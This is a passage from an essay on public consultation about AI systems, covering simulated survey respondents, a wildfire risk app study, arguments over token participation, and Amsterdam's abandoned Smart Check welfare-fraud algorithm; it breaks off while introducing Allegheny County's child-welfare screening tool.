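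Small samples work much better for common problems. Hosseini and colleagues cite usability research in which 5 to 15 people were enough to reveal many of the difficulties users have understanding a screen. If a screen confuses 30 percent of people, five interviews will include at least one person it confuses 83 percent of the time, and fifteen almost always will.

### The system changes after launch

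Interviewees comment on one version of a system, but the department may later change how it works or what it is for, and their approval may have depended on the details that changed. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, found that people became less willing to let an AI program handle welfare claims as its error rate rose. Someone who accepts a tool that wrongly rejects 5 percent more claims than human staff has not agreed to one that wrongly rejects 20 percent more.

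Systems built on somebody else's language model can change without any decision by the organization that uses them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a paper on simulated experiments, describes earlier work in which different models given the same written specification produced significantly different patterns of answers. That work was a research comparison, not a test of a live service, but a city whose chatbot runs on a vendor's model could see a similar shift after an upgrade, even if the city's instructions stay the same. It is unclear how often such changes hurt the people a team once consulted, partly because a team that consults only once has no routine way of finding out.

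### Nobody owes the participants an answer

After a one-off consultation, the team can leave participants guessing how it used their advice, if at all. Participants then can't correct anything the team misunderstood, and the team never has to explain why it rejected a request.

After weeks of public protest, the superintendent answered Boston's families in a letter, published by the television station WHDH, conceding that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". School parents can organize such protests partly because they all see the same timetable, whereas each applicant for housing sees only their own result.

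The department could reply cheaply by sending all fifteen tenants a page listing what they had asked for, what it had decided and why. It would still have the final say, but tenants could at least point out any request it had misunderstood.

### Can outsiders stand in for affected people?

A department that can't keep consulting applicants might ask sympathetic outsiders to imagine the applicants' point of view. Dong and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics, tested how well this works for welfare benefits in three online studies with 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

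The first study, in February 2022, had 987 American participants, chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20 percent were claiming welfare benefits. Participants compared human staff, who took eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. They rated their preference for each of 36 combinations of speed and error rate, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). The researchers randomly assigned some people to answer for themselves and others to predict the other group's answers.

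Claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to use the AI. When non-claimants predicted claimants' answers, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points. That error is about as large as the real gap, so on average non-claimants did no better than if they had assumed that claimants thought as they did.

The second study, in September 2022, had 1,462 British participants, 48 percent of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. To encourage accuracy, the researchers paid those predicting the other group's answers an extra three pence for each prediction within five points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, when the real gap between the groups was 5.7. Claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which was not statistically different from zero. The researchers found no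 credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon.

This result is awkward for teams that use stand-ins, because they often choose people who share a background with the group or have regular contact with it. Caseworkers might still do better than the general public, since they deal with claims every day, but the study did not test them.

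In the third study, run in December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, although speed is the main benefit governments advertise. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Claimants also misjudged non-claimants, underestimating how much they cared about accuracy.

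The gaps are modest. A difference of six points on a 100-point scale would not lead a city to build a completely different system, and individuals within each group differed far more than the group averages did. The studies also covered only one kind of trade-off and drew all their participants from a single online research platform. Still, they show fairly convincingly that non-claimants consistently overestimate claimants' acceptance of AI. A city that relied on well-meaning outsiders would probably underestimate claimants' opposition.

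### Can a language model stand in?

Some organizations now use language models to simulate respondents. In the simplest method, they give the model details such as a person's age, sex and education, and ask how that person would answer. In a more elaborate method, they build a "digital twin" by giving the model a long record of one real person's earlier answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, built digital twins of Americans from their answers to about 500 questions each. They then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins and compared 164 outcomes. The twins were 75 percent accurate, compared with 63 percent for random answers. Within statistical error, they were no more accurate than simple demographic profiles. For estimating the population's average answer, the whole panel of twins was about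 as good as asking ten real people.

The detailed records did help tell people apart. The correlation between the twins and the people they simulated was only about 0.2, but a conventional statistical model would need answers to the new questions from about 180 people to match it. That might be useful to a market researcher, but it is less useful to a housing department because the twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views.

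The twins ran on GPT-4.1, which has long been overtaken, but later evidence gives little sign that newer models solve the problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that takes a person's demographics and returns the most common answer among real people who share them. The models at best tied with the table on the American survey and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international one.

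The models also exaggerated how much identity predicts people's views. Among real Americans, political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers it explained up to about 67 percent. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. When Chen and colleagues used the simulated answers to choose which group a product team should target, the choice was wrong in at least half the cases.

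Polling researchers have reached a similar view. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), finds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. Chen and colleagues found that models reproduced the overall spread of answers reasonably well. But a model can do this and still misrepresent particular groups, and affected communities are often small parts of a population.

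Even an excellent simulation would lack new information. It can produce what a shift worker might say about a housing score, but it can't reveal that the score misread that worker's income last March. Checking simulated answers with real people also uses up some of the time saved. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a study of how qualitative researchers view simulated interviewees, warns that reading inaccurate versions of their own experiences could distress community members.

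Simulated respondents may have a narrower use in testing questions before real people answer them. *UnexpectedParrots* proposes giving a draft questionnaire to simulated people from different groups and reading the models' reasoning to check whether the groups interpreted each question the same way. If the simulation is wrong, the researchers have wasted some effort on rewording, but real people still give the answers.

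### The best case for a single round

The Los Angeles wildfire study shows that a team can learn a lot from one round of interviews if it asks early enough. Hosseini and colleagues began work after the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025, which destroyed more than 16,000 structures. Their proposed app would combine residents' photographs of their houses with satellite images, weather data and fire records, then give each house a risk score and suggest improvements. At the time of the study, the app consisted of eight sketched screens, and nobody had trained a model.

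In December 2025, seven residents attended a 90-minute online town hall that alternated between presentations, discussion and survey questions. Another 23 watched a recording of the presentations and completed the same survey by mid-March 2026. Two thirds of the 30 said they were likely to use the app. Privacy or data security was the most common concern, chosen by 18 of the 28 people who answered that question. Cost was the most common obstacle to following the app's advice.

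The researchers grouped the responses under nine headings. For each one they recorded the evidence, the design requirements that followed from it and what might go wrong if developers ignored them. Three examples give the idea:

| What residents raised | What the researchers required |
|---|---|
| Insurers might get hold of the data, though some residents wanted records to show their own insurer | No connection to insurers by default, but residents can export their records |
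| Repairs cost money, and people in apartments or rented homes may lack the authority to make changes | Show the cost and permissions for each suggestion, and tailor suggestions to owners and renters |
| Vacant lots and neighbors' vegetation affect a home's risk | Explain which neighborhood conditions count, and test the app in varied neighborhoods before calling it fair |

These requirements affect what data the app collects, who can see it and what the risk score has to take into account, as well as how the screens look. Asking early made them easier to meet, because there was no finished model to throw away. Each requirement is listed beside the comments that led to it, so an outsider could later check whether the finished app meets it.

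The main weakness is that few of the participants had been affected by wildfire. The researchers encouraged people from Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to join, but only three came from Pasadena and none from the other two. Of the 30 respondents, 83.3 percent had never experienced a wildfire evacuation or property damage. The makeup of the group may have affected the design. Respondents reported only modest concern about wildfire, so the researchers required the app to be framed as help with preparation rather than as an alarm. People who had lost their homes might have asked for something blunter.

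The researchers also took the app's purpose as given. The survey's 31 questions cover topics such as trust, layout and likelihood of use, and the discussion prompts cover what stood out or was missing. None covers whether the app should be built, or whether the money would do more good spent on clearing brush.

The study also cannot show that the requirements work. The research team wrote them, and no developer has yet tested them in a working app. A careful designer might have included some of them, such as a plain-language data policy and a way to delete photographs, without asking anyone. The ban on automatic links to insurers is more specific, but it will protect residents only if whoever eventually runs the app keeps to it. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They plan to work with residents of the burned areas and test a prototype, so they intended this round,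 though unusually good, to be the first of several.

### When one round is enough

One round can be enough for a small, reversible change to a system that people already know. Suppose the housing department has kept a waiting list for years and wants to reword the letter that tells applicants their position on it. Fifteen applicants could read a draft and explain what they think it means. They know how the list works, so they don't have to imagine it. Fifteen people will nearly always find a problem as common as confusing wording, and the department can correct a bad letter the following month.

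More generally, a single round is a reasonable choice when all of these conditions hold:

- The people consulted come from the group that the change will affect, and they have experience of the existing system.
- They broadly agree with the purpose of the change.
- The problems worth finding are common, or a rare one would do little damage before somebody noticed.
- The organization can undo the change quickly, and people have an easy way to complain.
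- The organization tells participants what it concluded.

The fourth condition matters a great deal, because a complaints line can catch what the interviews missed. The tool for ranking applicants is far from meeting it, because a family wrongly placed too low may wait years longer for a home, and reversing the rule later won't undo that wait.

A change can also look smaller than it is. Sending the waiting-list notices by text message would take an engineer a few days, but an applicant with a new phone number could miss the offer of an apartment. If the department also kept mailing the letters for the first few months, it would find out which applicants weren't getting the texts before anyone missed an offer.

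## Is token participation wrong, or is it better than nothing?

Interviews that teach an organization little don't necessarily wrong anyone, but critics of token participation usually make a moral complaint as well. They would say that the housing department wronged the fifteen tenants it interviewed, or the applicants it claimed to be consulting. Defenders reply that asking nobody would have been worse.

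Both sides may be right, because a consultation can be wrong in two ways. It can give people less than the department owes them, or it can leave them worse off than if it had never happened. Critics make five main arguments, and some of these show only that the department owes people more.

### A claim to a say

Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, starts from a simple intuition: people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. Political theorists call the resulting rule the all-affected principle. Applied to the housing tool, the argument goes:

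1. Everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.
2. The tool's scoring rules affect how long applicants wait for a home.
3. Interviews that the department is free to ignore give applicants no influence over those rules.
4. So the department has not given applicants the say it owes them.

The first premise is harder to apply than it looks. According to Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought the premise was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately noticed its odd consequences. Different decisions in one city affect different residents, so each decision might need its own electorate. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections.

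Deciding whom to include is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part. If the department ranks families by how long they have lived in the city, newcomers lose out, whereas ranking by income hurts other people. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Taken seriously, this would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that could affect them.

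Other theorists narrow the principle. Some count only important interests, such as health or a home, while others include only people subject to the decision maker's authority. Housing applicants qualify easily under the first version and probably under the second, since they can't get public housing without accepting the department's ranking. The choice matters much more for a general-purpose AI model, which could affect almost anyone but has authority over nobody.

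Theorists also disagree about how much say each person should have. One option is an equal vote for everyone affected beyond some threshold. Another is influence in proportion to the stakes, which Fung and Gray consider the more natural reading. Parent-teacher associations work roughly this way, because they admit the people a school affects most. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a third option, from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. A family on the waiting list could then use most of its votes on housing and none on parking.

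The fifteen tenants are a poor choice of interviewees on any of these views, because the tool may never rank them. But the argument doesn't show that interviewing them did any harm. If the department had interviewed nobody, applicants would still have had no influence.

### An implied promise

A different complaint is that the department misled the people it interviewed:

1. By inviting tenants to "help shape" the tool, the department led them to expect that their answers could change it.
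2. The tenants gave their time, and perhaps private information, because they expected this.
3. The department already knew that nothing they said would change the tool.
4. It is wrong to get something from people by encouraging a belief you know to be false.
5. So the department wronged the tenants.

If the premises are true, the tenants would have been better off without the interviews, because no one would have misled them with an invitation. But the third premise is often false, because many teams have not made up their minds and only keep the right to decide. A department that listens with an open mind and then rejects every suggestion has not deceived anyone.

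The invitation would not have been deceptive if it had said, "We will listen, but we will decide ourselves," and both halves were true. To keep the promise to listen, someone with the authority to change the tool must consider the answers while changes are still possible. The department should also say what it has already decided, such as whether to use software at all. And tenants must feel free to decline, which they may not when the organization asking is also their landlord.

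Even if the city is completely candid with the tenants, people who read in the annual report that it "engaged the community" could still be misled, because they never saw the invitation. Applicants would also still have no influence over the scoring rules, even if everyone knew it.

### Knowledge taken for someone else's gain

Participants give an organization knowledge that it would otherwise have to buy or do without. Critics call this exchange extractive if the organization keeps the lasting benefit. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) supports this criticism with the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of exploitation, which she describes as a social process that transfers one group's energies to another and so produces an unequal distribution.

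Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, illustrate the worry with an invented case. A technology company wants its image generator to depict Vietnamese culture accurately. It pays Thuy, a cultural preservation activist in Vietnam, a single fee to label photographs of cultural artifacts. The company then puts the improved model behind a paywall, so Thuy's community has to pay for accuracy that its members supplied. Textbook publishers that can now generate convincing pictures may stop hiring Vietnamese advisers. Others may use the more realistic images for impersonation or misinformation.

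Paying participants answers part of the complaint. Wielinga and Buijsman think paid participation need not be more exploitative than other paid work. But Thuy was paid, so the remaining objection must be about who controls and profits from the result. Consultants don't usually own a share of the products they advise on either, and few people think this exploits them. However, consultants can negotiate a fee and walk away, while Thuy's community has to live with the model's effects whatever the fee was. This suggests that participants need bargaining power as well as pay.

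The case shows how extraction could happen but not how often it does. Dalal and colleagues also say they don't want existing participatory projects to stop. The argument is weaker for the housing department because it doesn't sell anything. If the interviews improve the tool, applicants benefit, though the tenants who gave up an hour to be interviewed may not.

Longer participation can extract more unpaid work from a community. The fifteen interviews took fifteen hours of tenants' time, while a panel of twelve people meeting for two hours a month would take 576 hours over two years. Anyone who objects to one-off consultation because it is unpaid work should object much more strongly to an unpaid partnership.

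### Asked but not believed

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argued that people can be wronged as knowers. In *testimonial injustice*, a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker too little credibility. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people struggle to understand an experience or explain it to others because their society lacks the concepts for it. Those concepts are missing partly because people in their position had little part in forming the society's shared ideas.

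Both could happen in a housing interview. A tenant might say that the city's records misstate the income of people who work irregular shifts. If the engineers, out of prejudice, dismiss this as an anecdote when they would have believed a payroll company, they have committed testimonial injustice. Another tenant might find it humiliating to prove the same poverty to office after office, but the interviewer's form may only have room for "factors relevant to priority".

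Inviting people to participate can hurt them. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes several ways this happens. An institution may ask people of color about subtle racial slights and then expect them to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding, which is almost impossible. It may also keep asking an excluded group to fill gaps that the exclusion created. Pohlhaus compares this to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps.

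*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public-sector AI, describes a related problem in which agencies have become very good at documenting what communities tell them, but the documents don't constrain what the agencies do. The paper suggests that this happens wherever record-keeping stands between affected people and decisions about them, which is a broad conclusion to draw from the two areas it compares.

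But disbelieving people is different from overruling them. The department might accept everything a tenant says about shift work and still decide that fixing the records would cost too much. The tenant could call this unfair, but it is not an epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense. Fricker also holds that prejudice can keep people from being asked in the first place, so to avoid the charge, the department would have to listen better rather than cancel the interviews.

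### Borrowed legitimacy

The argument with the widest consequences is about people who never took part:

1. A consultation makes a decision look as though the affected community helped shape it.
2. Officials, journalists and residents are then less likely to challenge the decision.
3. In a token consultation, the community had no power to shape it.
4. So the consultation protects the decision from challenges without having earned that protection.

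Van Geuns argues in *Beyond the Façade* (2025) that organizations collect criticism, turn it into harmless reports, and present them as evidence that they are doing something. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024) compares the practice to security theater, meaning visible measures that do little to improve safety. At worst, the practice makes harmful systems seem normal by convincing the public that safeguards exist. If this is right, fifteen interviews could leave thousands of applicants worse off than no interviews.

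These are critics' observations rather than measurements, and the second premise is the weakest part of the argument because consultation does not always protect a decision. Boston's school district consulted widely, but angry parents still defeated its new timetable. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether consultation makes people more accepting of decisions.

### Experiments on voice without influence

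In this research, "voice" means a chance to tell a decision maker what you think. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the best-known test of voice without influence in 1990. They gave each undergraduate in the study a task and a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the goal, others only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest not at all.

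Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The students' sense of control over the goal explained only part of the benefit of speaking, so they seem to have valued being heard partly for its own sake.

This result supports both sides. Wielinga and Buijsman cite work by Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that when an authority treats people respectfully, it shows them that they have standing in their community. If so, a hearing benefits people even when it changes nothing. But the result also means that an organization can make a decision seem fairer by holding a hearing after it has already decided.

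The experiment also suggests that organizations could be candid and still benefit from consulting people. The students who spoke last knew that the goal was already set, and being heard still helped. A department that fears an honest invitation would defeat the purpose of its interviews may be wrong, at least about how fair people will think it is.

Consulting people can improve their opinion of an institution without necessarily making them happier with its decision. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports that a fair outcome matters more for satisfaction with the result, while a fair procedure matters more for how people judge the institution. A family with a low housing score may stay angry about the score but think better of the department, which is one reason satisfaction surveys can mislead evaluators. A better reputation may be enough for an organization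 that wants legitimacy.

Giving people a say can also backfire. In experiments by Robert Folger and colleagues in the late 1970s, participants did some work and another person divided the pay unfairly. Some participants could first say what division they thought was fair, which often made them more accepting of the result. But when they learned that a peer also considered the division unfair, this benefit could disappear or even turn into greater resentment, which researchers call the *frustration effect*.

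If the same holds outside the laboratory, token consultation will pacify isolated people more easily than organized ones. The department interviewed the tenants separately, so they may never discuss their experiences with each other, as Boston's parents could easily do.

Wielinga and Buijsman also describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after they were allowed to discuss and change the division, even though 80 percent of the groups left it as it was. They may have valued the discussion or found that they could not improve on the algorithm. Either way, they had the power to change the result, which participants in a token consultation lack.

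Martin and Waldman (2022) found that people considered an algorithm's decision illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, even when the outcome was good for the person concerned. This suggests that, even if the process is pleasant, families may still consider a housing tool illegitimate if they know it ranks them by something they find offensive.

The experiments on voice were short and had low stakes, so they are weak evidence about people waiting years for a home. They also measured opinions, not whether people later protested, sued or voted differently. They support the claim that token consultation can make institutions look fairer, but the claim that it prevents challenges to those institutions is still mostly a reasonable guess.

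### When two hours are better than none

The obvious defence of a two-hour consultation is that two hours are better than none, and critics tend to dismiss this argument too quickly.

Two hours of consultation can reveal common problems, such as a confusing form. They can also change a plan when the people in charge are willing to listen, as Arnstein's Denver planners were. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that listening to people matters even if it does not improve the outcome. But they add that decision makers must be willing to consider people's needs and must make that willingness clear, a condition that an interview nobody reads doesn't meet.

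A weak consultation can also produce evidence against the organizers' own plan. Reporters used the Boston district's survey against its plan, which they could not have done if the district had not run the survey.

If critics accept nothing less than a partnership, a team with a launch in three weeks will probably skip the interviews rather than form one.

So whether token consultation is better than nothing depends on what would have happened without it:

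| Without the interviews | Probable effect of holding them |
|---|---|
| The engineers would have finished the tool alone | Helpful, if someone reads the answers and the city does not exaggerate their influence |
| A tenants' association would have protested | Harmful, if the interviews use up its time or make its complaints look settled |
| The city council would have ordered an independent review | Harmful, if the council accepts the interviews instead |
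| Residents would have voted on the tool | Harmful, if the interviews replace a binding decision with advice |

The first row is probably the most common case for small projects. Housing applicants have no association to organize a protest, so canceling the interviews is unlikely to cause one. The department can still do harm by overstating what the interviews meant.

The other rows matter more when people are already organized or a public decision is near. The railway workers in Örebro might have demanded a halt to the planning system earlier if they had not had seats in management's project groups. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* notes that some American jurisdictions have responded to organized resistance to data centers and police algorithms by strengthening the procedures for public input. Better procedures are welcome, but opponents who were close to winning a moratorium would be worse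 off accepting a hearing instead.

Displacement isn't inevitable. Boston's parents protested after the consultation, and in Amsterdam the advisory council of welfare recipients used its consultative role to reject the city's fraud-detection algorithm. Displacement is also hard to prove, because nobody can observe a protest or a law that never happened. Cases like Örebro make it plausible but don't show how common it is.

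Birhane and colleagues sensibly favor participation in AI development while holding that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics and should not appear to. A company's user panel can reasonably advise on how a chatbot explains its mistakes. But if the company tells legislators that the panel makes regulation unnecessary, it is using the panel to avoid people with real authority over it.

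### Should elected bodies decide instead?

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the call for broader and deeper public participation in AI altogether. Himmelreich argues that such participation has weak moral grounds, duplicates existing institutions, takes resources in ways that lead to injustice, is morally short-sighted, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it.

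Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain the first objection, which comes from Himmelreich. Democratic participation is slow and expensive, and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It might be justified if a system coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these on its own. It coerces people only in areas that were already coercive, such as courts and public administration, and its large effects come from the institutions around it. Those institutions already have some democratic oversight, and Himmelreich would rather improve that oversight by making administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

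Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. They acknowledge that this is not the usual meaning of coercion, and it is a very broad one. People can't easily opt out of electricity or banking either, but few would conclude that every decision about a power grid needs public participation. Their stronger reply is that designers build values into a system, for instance when they decide what counts as "fair", so its effects can't all be blamed on the surrounding institution.

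Wielinga and Buijsman challenge Himmelreich with examples. Social networks and search engines have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so those effects can't be attributed to an older institution. Public-sector tools can also escape elected oversight. Research they cite on Dutch municipalities found that civil servants often develop such systems without a policy decision by politicians. Himmelreich could reply that the remedy is more control by the elected council, not workshops. That is a good reply, but making it means conceding that existing oversight often fails.

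The objection that participation takes time and money is more troubling for people who want it to help the disadvantaged. Himmelreich writes that the most marginalized "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organize. A process open to everyone may therefore favor people with more free time. Wielinga and Buijsman largely accept the problem. They point out that some people who receive unemployment benefits cannot work, and so may be unable to participate either. If effective participation isn't possible, they think it is unfair to ask for it, and that officials should find another way to understand those people's needs.

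This objection is weaker against token consultation, which asks little of people, than against the longer partnerships critics want in its place. Mushkani answers that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure, and that they should weigh the cost of participation against the consequences of a harmful or mistrusted system. In Mushkani's view, residents don't need to set technical parameters as long as they have power over the system's goals, limits and acceptable risks. Mushkani concedes that organized interests can take control of a local body, and that local deliberation can exclude people who are already left out.

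Some philosophers think the skeptics have gone too far. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) call eight common arguments against democratizing AI misconceptions, though they allow that it may have real drawbacks. In an essay for Publix, Zimmermann argues that good collective decisions about AI also need expertise beyond the technical. Engineers can estimate how often a housing score will be wrong, but they are not trained to decide whether a family with a sick child should come before one that has waited longer.

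The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Himmelreich wants AI to be under democratic control, and Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part. They mainly disagree over whether elected institutions are enough. Wielinga and Buijsman give a good reason to think they sometimes aren't. A system ordered by an elected government can still oppress a minority whose views nobody heard.

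In the housing case, the city council could debate the scoring rules in public and vote on them. Voters could then remove the people who set the rules, which is worth more to applicants than fifteen interviews. But most voters already have homes, and some applicants are not citizens, so the council could easily favor long-standing residents over newcomers. Interviews would help the council see how such a rule would affect applicants, but the department would have no good reason to offer them instead of the vote.

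## What happens when affected people object to the whole project?

Suppose the fifteen tenants had told the housing department not to rank families with software at all. The engineers could have met smaller objections by rewording a letter or giving income less weight, but no change to the tool would have met this one. Their objection would be a *refusal*, a community's judgment that nobody should build or use a system. The department would have had to either stop or go ahead and admit that it was overruling the tenants.

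A good test of participation is whether affected people can refuse the project. An organization can grant dozens of smaller requests and still keep full control over the main decision, so a long list of changes is weak evidence that it shared power. Participants could not rule out AI in any of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Better evidence comes from a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam, a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, and the data centers that American towns voted on in November 2026.

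### Amsterdam's welfare council says no

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may come late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would eventually replace the caseworker in choosing whom to investigate.

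The fullest account of the project is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists obtained several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants.

Amsterdam officials wanted to avoid repeating earlier scandals. The national government had used an algorithm to look for child care benefits fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out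 of debt collection.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, about two years into the work, and two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop because the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens".

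A project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud. It worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. It also thought the invasion of privacy was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would have to score 1,600 people to find about 48 cases of fraud. However, the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if officials discover them later.

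The development team treated the advice as a list of corrections. It dropped age and some other variables, took more care over personal data, and carried on. The council had nothing more to do with the project.

Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. He may be right that they would never have agreed, but welfare recipients had good reason to be afraid after the child care affair, and the council also gave specific arguments. If the city expected the council to object no matter what, then it was only asking for help with the details, and it should have told the members so.

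### Two accounts of the pilot

The first tests, in May 2022, supported the council's fear of bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also checked the city's caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

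To correct the model, the team changed its training so that past serious errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those by applicants with Western nationalities counted for more. In further tests, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared, and the model seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

From April to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while an employee reviewed each one separately. The elected city council had learned of the project only in March. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

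The city and the journalists disagree about how the pilot went:

| | City's project summary | Journalists' investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right applications | The model appeared to do better than the old method | It did no better than caseworkers |
| Number of people flagged | Fewer people wrongly flagged | More people flagged in total |
| Bias | Inconclusive | More likely to wrongly flag women, Dutch nationals and applicants with children |

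The two accounts of accuracy can't both be right. If the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at choosing whom to flag, it must have wrongly flagged more people. The journalists' account is more convincing because they analyzed the city's data and published their method, while the city's summary contains no figures.

The two sides are closer on bias. De Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, which is roughly what "inconclusive" means. The finding about parents came from the journalists' analysis, and a city spokesperson said the city had not checked whether applicants had children. The Max Planck Society's article on the case also lists immigrants among those the program flagged disproportionately. This matches the first tests but not the pilot, in which the bias was reversed.

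The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the staff. The city wrote that description for the start of the pilot and has not updated it with the results.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, although the project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The elected council backed his decision the following April.

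The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, Smart Check would have paid for itself in about three months, so trying it was not absurd. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

The city wrote in its summary that participation played "a crucial role" in development. That is fair for the changes to the variables, though whether they count as influence depends on what the city would have done anyway. It is generous about how the city treated the council's main advice, which was to "stop". The council gave that advice in March 2022, and the city stopped 20 months later because it could not rule out discrimination.

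The pilot also never addressed the objection about proportionality, because it tested only whether the model was fair and accurate. If the model had passed both tests, the city would probably have kept it, even though it would still have scored every applicant to catch the fraudulent 3 percent. The council's opposition may have made the project harder to defend after the bad results. Groot Wassink said other parties would rightly have criticized him for defending a biased algorithm, but he didn't mention the council in that explanation.

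After stopping the project, the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and its distrust of recipients, but the city offered none of this when it presented its algorithm.

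The Participation Council ended in 2024. The city's summary gives no reason, so it would be unfair to call this a punishment for the refusal. But welfare recipients no longer have that council to speak for them if the city proposes another algorithm.

### How an objection disappeared in Allegheny County

Anyone can at least find out that the council in Amsterdam said no, but the most basic objection to the child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is much harder to find in the county's own documents.

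The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into use in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool uses data the county already holds to give the family a risk score. Critics object that it treats signs of poverty as signs that parents are dangerous.

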